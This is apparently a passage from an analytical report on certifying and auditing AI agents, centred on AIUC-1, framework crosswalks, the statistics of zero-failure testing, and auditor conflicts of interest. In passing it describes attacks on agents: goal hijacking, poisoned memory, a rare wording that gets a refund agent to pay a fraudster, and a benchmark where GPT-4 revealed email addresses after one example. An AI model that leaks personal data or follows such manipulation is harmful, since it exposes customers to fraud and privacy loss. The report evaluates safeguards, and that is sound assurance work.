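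Publishing the gaps is more candid than most marketing, but a "covered" threat may still get through. Sunglasses bases its comparison on 55 threat categories and also advertises 856 detection patterns. Both numbers count what the product looks for. They don't measure how many attacks it catches. A product could have many patterns for goal hijacking and still miss an attack rewritten to avoid them.

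*The CISO's Rosetta Stone* (2026), a page by the consultancy dig8ital, states that security chiefs' existing controls already cover "approximately 80%" of the risk from AI agents. The underlying point is sensible, since ordinary access control would have prevented several of the documented incidents. But 80% of "risk" could refer to entries on a list, controls in a catalogue or expected losses, and these would give different percentages. If the list were the five enterprise concerns, security controls would partly cover at most three of them (60%), because they contain nothing on discrimination and little on incorrect advice.

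### Frameworks that govern different things

Dhiman argues that tables of matching controls can mislead even when each match looks reasonable, because matching controls does not remove the differences between frameworks. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to an organisation's management system, while the EU AI Act applies to individual AI systems and the companies that build, sell or use them. A bank-wide data quality policy could satisfy an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor but leave the bank without the records it needs under the Act for a particular credit-scoring system. One control may therefore have to produce several pieces of evidence.

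The frameworks also define risk differently. Under the Act, credit scoring is high-risk because it appears on a list. Under NIST's framework, the bank measures the risk in context and might conclude after careful testing that little remains. A crosswalk that merged the two results into "medium" would misstate both. Dhiman recommends recording each result separately, so that no one treats a good test result as cancelling a legal duty.

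The paper proposes five layers in place of a flat table: the purpose of a rule, whom or what it governs, how it defines risk, the controls it calls for, and the evidence that results. Dhiman follows protection against discrimination through all five. The principle leads to a company policy on fairness, then to a method for measuring bias, then to a specific legal duty on data, and finally to a completed bias evaluation. A reviewer using an ordinary crosswalk might mark the subject as matched after finding the policy. With the five layers, the reviewer could see that the bank had a policy and a method but had never carried out the evaluation.

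Dhiman explains persuasively why matches fail but has not tested the remedy. The paper applies it to two hypothetical cases, a credit-scoring system and a tool that prioritises medical scans, and proposes to measure later whether it reduces duplicated work in real organisations. The remedy also does little for agents specifically. Dhiman acknowledges that all three frameworks address agents only partially, so a company could reconcile them perfectly and still have no control for a poisoned memory.

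### From matched controls to measured behaviour

Galdon Clavell and colleagues go further and argue that frameworks built around controls also need to map each control to a measured property of the system. ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework mainly cover what an organisation does, such as whether it has a procedure for assessing impact. AIUC-1 is closer to the system because it requires technical tests, but in their view it mainly checks whether safeguards exist and operate. To describe how an agent behaves, an assessor needs a number and a rule for interpreting it.

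The paper's worked example is the leakage of personal data, which it matches to entries in seven frameworks, including AIUC-1 and the EU AI Act. It uses published results from DecodingTrust, a public benchmark, for a March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The test put people's email addresses into the model's prompt and measured how often the model later revealed them.

| Examples of disclosure shown to the model first | Addresses revealed | Severity, from 0 to 5 |
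|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1 |
| One | 51% | 4 |
| Three | 84% | 5 |

Eticas grades a risk by its worst result, so the model got an E, the lowest grade. A separate label, "systemic", records that more than one test went badly. The average disclosure rate, 45%, would have hidden the most useful finding, which is that the model refused a plain request every time but complied after a single example.

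The severity scale also depends on how the leak happens. The worst score takes a disclosure rate of 60% when someone has put the data into the conversation, but only 30% when a model reproduces personal data memorised in training, because the person asking has no reason to expect it. These thresholds are judgements that another auditor might set differently, and Eticas describes them as a first attempt. Others can dispute them because they are published, whereas the published AIUC-1 controls set no failure rate for their tests.

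This risk would have mapped to all seven frameworks whether the model revealed 0% of the addresses or 84%. A company can use the mapping to see which frameworks a test result might count toward, but each framework still has its own rules about scope and evidence. Galdon Clavell and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that mapping the risk once "discharges evidence" against all seven at the conceptual level.

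The example has other limits. The model is more than three years old, and the benchmark tested it without the filters and permissions of a finished product. A bank could put the same model behind software that removes email addresses from every answer and get a much lower rate. Eticas, which sells audits, keeps most of its other tests and thresholds private, so outsiders can't yet reproduce its grades for most risks.

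Eticas's published entry also lists mixing one customer's data with another's as a way personal data can leak, but the company has no test for it yet. This is probably the most important leak to measure for a bank whose customers all talk to the same agent. The entry shows that the test is missing, whereas a crosswalk would show the whole subject of personal data leakage as matched.

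## What a passed audit shows

An agent that passes thousands of tests can still fail hundreds of times in a million conversations. AIUC-1 certification adds an auditor's review to such tests, but AIUC itself writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells related insurance. There appears to be no published evidence that certified agents fail less often than uncertified ones, and older kinds of audit have a mixed record.

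### What 5,000 tests without a failure can establish

Suppose an assessor runs 5,000 tests on the bank's refund agent and it passes all of them. If the tests are independent and representative of real conversations, and the agent's true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when p is about 0.06% and smaller when p is higher, so 0.06% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. By the rule of three, the bound after n tests without a failure is roughly 3/n.

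The true failure rate could be zero, but the result is also consistent with a rate of 0.06%, or 600 failures in a million conversations. Lowering that upper bound to one in a million would take about three million tests with no failures. A single failure among the 5,000 tests would have raised the bound to about 0.095%.

Test cases are rarely independent. If the assessor wrote 100 scenarios and had software reword each one 50 times, the agent might pass or fail all 50 versions of a scenario together. The 5,000 tests would then provide only as much evidence as 100 independent ones, and the bound would be about 3%. Real test sets probably fall between these extremes, so a buyer needs to know the number of different scenarios as well as the total number of tests.

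The bound also assumes that the tests resemble what the agent will face, and an attacker can look for inputs unlike those tested. Suppose one wording in ten million always gets the agent to send money to a stranger. Five thousand randomly chosen wordings would have a 0.05% chance of including it. But a fraudster who found it once could use it every time and share it with others, and no failure rate estimated from a fixed set of attacks covers this case.

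An agent could resist every attack in an audit and still routinely give customers the wrong deadline for disputing a charge, because adversarial tests may include few of the simple questions customers ask most. The tests are also harder than most conversations, so an agent might fail them more often than it fails real customers.

Grading errors matter too. In results published by UK AISI, the British government's AI testing body, models grading the safety of agents' behaviour disagreed with human graders about 23% to 28% of the time. If a grading model missed a random fifth of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after 5,000 recorded passes would rise only from 0.06% to 0.075%. Always missing one kind of failure, such as an omitted deadline, would be much worse, because more tests would never reveal it.

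Finally, the result applies only to the version that the assessor tested, so the agent needs new tests if it gets a new model or tool. AIUC says that changes to the agent's memory, its customers and the threats it faces should also lead to a reassessment. A result can therefore go out of date even if the bank changes nothing, for example if attackers find a new method.

### The test results that companies announce

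Three companies with AIUC-1 certificates have announced how many tests their agents underwent. The last column gives the rule-of-three bound for each result, on the generous assumption that all the tests were independent and representative.

| Agent | Number of tests | Announced result | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs' voice agents | 5,835 | "Robustness", with no count of failures | Cannot be calculated |
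| Harvey's legal agents | More than 3,000 | No critical failures | About 0.1% for critical failures |
| KPMG's aIQ Capture | More than 900 | No critical or major vulnerabilities | About 0.3% for critical or major failures |

The figures for ElevenLabs come from *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, an article by Limebear on the company's own site. Harvey's *The First Certified AI Agents in Legal* reports that its agents passed with "zero critical failures", so there may have been failures that the testers rated less severe. Thirty minor failures in 3,000 tests would be a 1% failure rate, and a law firm might consider an invented citation serious even if the testers rated it minor.

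The totals also cover many different risks, so a large total can be weak evidence about a particular concern. ElevenLabs' tests covered 14 risk categories, or about 417 tests per category if AIUC divided them evenly. With no failures in a category, its upper bound would still be about 0.7%. On the same assumptions, Harvey's 86 categories would get about 35 tests each, with a bound of about 8%. The two companies evidently count categories at different levels of detail, so the difference doesn't mean that Harvey's agents had weaker tests.

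According to Limebear, certified companies receive a full audit report, and the process produces pass and fail rates for each category of risk. A buyer such as a bank can ask for those rates and the number of different scenarios behind them, which would be far more useful than the total in a press release.

### From scoping to certificate

Certification begins when a company decides which agent to submit. Sigman writes that companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest, such as those with the most sensitive data or the most freedom to act. The rest takes most organisations four to eight weeks:

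1. AIUC's team compares the company's policies, technical documents and safeguards with the standard.
2. The same team helps the company fix the gaps, for example by updating policies or adding technical safeguards.
3. AIUC attacks the agent in its production setting and tests it for false answers, leaks, unsafe tool calls and harmful outputs.
4. An outside auditor evaluates the evidence that the company meets the requirements.

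Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits against the standard, says the auditor's evidence includes production code, configuration and logs. Limebear counts 65 of the standard's 130 controls as mandatory and the rest as optional. A certificate is valid for 12 months, during which AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter. The auditor reviews the other controls once a year.

Accounts differ on who makes the final decision. Limebear, a customer, says the auditor does, but AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that it issues the certificate itself after reviewing the assessment. AIUC's auditor, Schellman (2026), also says that AIUC runs the tests and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects evidence and writes the report. AIUC and Schellman are better placed to know than Limebear.

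Four to eight weeks is enough time to test an agent but not to see how people run it. A SOC 2 Type 2 report covers months, which is long enough that staff may forget an access review or ignore an alert. An AIUC-1 auditor could look at older logs, but a company that added a control in week three has only a few weeks of evidence that it works. The second annual review should therefore be more informative than the first.

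The quarterly tests are an advantage over an annual audit because models and attacks change quickly, but they still leave gaps. If the bank's agent handled 10,000 conversations a day and began to fail just after a retest, it could handle about 900,000 more before the next test. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit. They should also ask what result would lead AIUC to suspend a certificate.

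A company that builds its agent on a certified platform can certify it faster. ElevenLabs tells customers that they start with up to 75% of the requirements already met. One customer, the Italian property site Immobiliare.it, certified a voice agent in four weeks and spent less than two hours of engineering time setting up the tests. Reusing the platform's audit evidence is sensible when the platform controls the safeguard, as with encryption or log storage. But the remaining requirements may carry most of the risk, because the customer writes the agent's instructions and chooses its tools and data.

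### Who accredits the auditors

Limebear confirms Zeltser's account that AIUC accredits the firms that audit against AIUC-1. The firms' announcements can give a different impression because they also mention ANAB, a US body that accredits organisations to issue ISO certificates. Schellman and Sensiba both hold ANAB accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, which is evidence that they can audit an AI management system but doesn't cover their work on AIUC-1.

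Sensiba's accreditation included a witness audit, in which an accreditor observes how a firm conducts a real audit. The firm first received provisional status while the witness audit was under way, and Sensiba (2026) announced full accreditation on 4 November. Its earlier announcement named five other firms that work with the standard: Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers an audit of operational controls for the same certificate.

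These are established firms with reputations to protect, and AIUC depends less on any one of them as their number grows. But no outside body checks whether AIUC accredits them well. By contrast, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects auditors of US public companies, looking for audits where the firm gathered too little evidence to support its opinion. The board's review of 2025 audits found significantly fewer such cases than a year earlier, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Nobody publishes a comparable figure for AIUC-1 audits.

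The AICPA's joint certification with AIUC could bring more outside scrutiny. The Journal of Accountancy reports that it is in a pilot phase and should launch fully in early 2027. Bramwell describes it as a review of business risk. Accountants who perform the review would presumably have to follow their profession's independence rules, but AIUC would still have helped design the criteria.

### Certificates, the registry and insurance

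The certificates issued so far cover quite different products. KPMG (2026) lists the customer-service company Fin, the legal AI company Harvey, and the coding companies Cursor and Lovable among the holders. In *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability*, Moras describes an audit of Cursor's controls combined with attacks on the product. Bramwell (2026) reports in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* that BlackLine calls itself the first "agentic financial operations platform" with a certificate.

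A certificate's scope can be narrow. KPMG's own certificate covers aIQ Capture, an agent that interviews KPMG's staff by voice and summarises what they know, but not other AI that KPMG might use for a client. Aisha Tahirkheli, a KPMG principal, told CFO Dive that certification is evidence of rigour but does not remove the risks, and that not every agent needs it.

Since 30 June 2026, certified companies have also been able to display an AIUC-1 mark in the STAR registry, a public list of cloud and AI providers and their security credentials. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), which runs the registry, presents it as a sign of independent validation. A company must already have a STAR listing and an AIUC-1 certificate to add the mark, so it makes the certificate easier to find but involves no new test of the agent. The alliance is also a technical contributor to AIUC-1, so its recognition isn't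 entirely independent. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for UiPath* (2026) describes the standard as covering a specific AI system or product but doesn't name UiPath's. A buyer would have to ask UiPath which agent AIUC tested.

Insurance is the most unusual part of the arrangement. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* describes a policy that covers what ElevenLabs' agents do when customers deploy them. If such a policy covered the bank's refund agent, the insurer might repay money the agent sent to a fraudster. That would help the bank whether or not the tests were good, but the bank would need to read the limits and exclusions, because a policy that covers stolen refunds might not cover a discrimination claim.

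### One company in several roles

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser considers the incentives this creates the most important issue with AIUC-1, and cites Zack Korman, who argues that the arrangement creates conflicts of interest at every step. A company that earns more when more agents pass has a reason to make passing easier, even if nobody intends to weaken the standard.

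AIUC-1 vendors choose their own auditor, so a firm known for easy audits could attract more business. Zeltser compares this arrangement with credit ratings, where companies that issue bonds pay the agencies that rate them. That practice contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

Step 2 of the certification process adds a conflict of interest that Zeltser doesn't discuss. AIUC's team helps a company fix its gaps and then tests the result, so it partly judges its own advice. For this reason, international rules prohibit bodies that certify management systems from consulting on the systems they certify. AIUC's outside auditor reduces the problem for policies and documents, but AIUC runs the technical tests itself.

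AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents. The argument has a respectable precedent in Underwriters Laboratories, the US product-testing organisation, which fire insurers backed in the 1890s because they would have to pay when faulty electrical equipment burned down a building. Credit rating agencies, by contrast, did not have to repay investors when highly rated bonds failed.

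The strength of the reply depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. Suppose certifying a weak agent would earn AIUC $100,000 in fees and commissions and add $200,000 in expected claims. If AIUC bore all the claims, it would lose $100,000 and should refuse the certificate. If other insurers bore 90% of them, AIUC would pay only $20,000 and gain $80,000 overall. ElevenLabs said its certification allowed "leading insurers" to write the cover, so other companies probably bear at least part of the risk. Those insurers would have their own reason to demand good tests, but they would rely on AIUC's results.

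Insurance also gives AIUC a financial reason to prevent only the losses that people would claim for. A customer who never learns that the agent gave her the wrong deadline won't file a claim, and neither will an applicant who doesn't know that the agent rejected people like him more often than others. The founders' argument is therefore stronger for stolen money and leaked data than for incorrect advice and discrimination, which are also the two concerns that AIUC-1's controls cover least well.

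Having one tester prevents a vendor from shopping around for an easy technical test, but a flaw that the tester misses could go undetected in every certified agent. Suppose ten banks each use a test that has a 10% chance of missing a certain flaw. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If all ten banks rely on the same test, the chance is 10%. In a filing to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC warned of this kind of problem, which it called "correlated false confidence". The same filing recommends that assessors disclose their methods, limitations and conflicts of interest. A buyer could reasonably ask AIUC for the same disclosures, including how much of the insured loss it bears.

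Some of the best evidence that such incentives matter comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly placed some factories under a different system. The researchers assigned these factories' auditors at random, a central fund paid the auditors, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. Pollution is easier to measure than an agent's judgement, so auditors of AI agents probably have more room to be lenient.

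### New York City's hiring-algorithm audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is a close precedent for auditing AI agents for discrimination. Since July 2023, it has required audits of some hiring software. An employer that uses such a tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity within the year before use. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

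For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, both under 5%. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because the law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer might have no such tool, or might have decided that its tool is exempt because a manager has the final say. AIUC-1 gives vendors similar discretion over what counts as an agent, although a buyer can at least see whether a vendor holds a certificate.

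Enforcement did little to answer the question. The New York State Comptroller reviewed it in December 2025 and found that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had received only two complaints in the law's first two years. The department had examined 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools never reached the right department.

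A complaint-based system works poorly here because rejected applicants seldom know that software scored them. Employers with poor results also have little reason to publish them, since a first violation costs at most $500 and a published impact ratio of 0.60 could become evidence in a lawsuit.

The New York law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool. It also doesn't cover age or disability. The largest group of people in *Mobley v. Workday* is suing over age discrimination, and an audit that met all the law's requirements would not have examined that claim. The record shows that an audit requirement achieves little if the audited companies decide whether it applies and nobody checks. It doesn't show that bias audits themselves are useless, because few employers visibly carried them out.

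### Whether security audits prevent breaches

Security audits have existed for much longer than audits of AI agents, but there is little good evidence on whether companies with ISO/IEC 27001 certificates or SOC 2 reports suffer fewer breaches. SOC 2 reports are usually confidential, so researchers can't easily tell which companies have one. Many breaches never become public. Companies that seek certificates also tend to differ from those that don't, for instance by holding more data worth stealing. Simply comparing the two groups' breach rates could therefore make a useful audit look harmful or a useless one look effective.

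Studies of related schemes have found different results. Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, compared US hospitals that had attested to meeting a federal standard for electronic records with similar hospitals that had not. The attesting hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, but the improvement did not continue the following year. Accidental breaches by staff rose at first and later fell, and attestation made no detectable difference to deliberate breaches by insiders. The hospitals attested to their own compliance, so an outside audit might do better.

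Two certification schemes report much more favourable figures. HITRUST says 0.59% of its certified environments reported a breach in 2024. The British government says organisations with the controls of Cyber Essentials, its basic security scheme, make 92% fewer insurance claims. Basic controls probably prevent many ordinary attacks. But HITRUST's figure depends on customers' reports about the certified part of their systems, and careful organisations may be more likely to join either scheme. Neither figure shows how the same organisations would have fared without the certificate.

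A passed audit doesn't rule out a serious breach. The US retailer Target passed a payment-card security audit in September 2013, about two months before attackers began stealing some 40 million card numbers from it.

Certificates can attract untrustworthy companies. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) studied TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it, because dubious sites had more to gain from a seal and TRUSTe did little to keep them out. Sites with a stricter competitor's seal were slightly more likely to be trustworthy than sites without it. In 2014, TRUSTe settled US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 promised annual reviews between 2006 and 2013. Buyers could not tell from the seal whether a site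 had been reviewed that year.

AIUC-1 demands far more than TRUSTe did, since it involves an outside auditor and thousands of tests. The TRUSTe case is relevant mainly to AIUC-1's quarterly retests, which give the certificate much of its value but aren't visible to buyers. AIUC could address this by publishing the date and scope of each agent's latest retest.

### Do certified agents fail less often?

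No published study appears to compare the failures of certified agents with those of similar uncertified agents. Announcements from certified companies report tests passed before or during certification, not what happened to customers afterwards. AIUC launched the standard only in 2025, so the lack of such a study is not evidence that certification is ineffective.

There may also be too few certified agents to tell reliably whether certification reduces incidents. Suppose 1% of uncertified agents had a serious incident each year and certification halved that rate. Researchers would need roughly 4,700 agents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 20% and 10%, about 200 in each group would be enough. A study that counted smaller, more common failures, such as refunds that staff had to reverse, could therefore produce an answer much sooner.

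A comparison of certified and uncertified agents would have to account for the possibility that careful companies are more likely to seek certification. One way is to compare the same agents before and after certification, alongside agents still waiting for their audit. Insurers will gradually collect some of the necessary data, because they learn of claims and know which agents hold certificates. For the comparison to work, they would also have to insure some agents without certificates and record how many conversations each agent handled.
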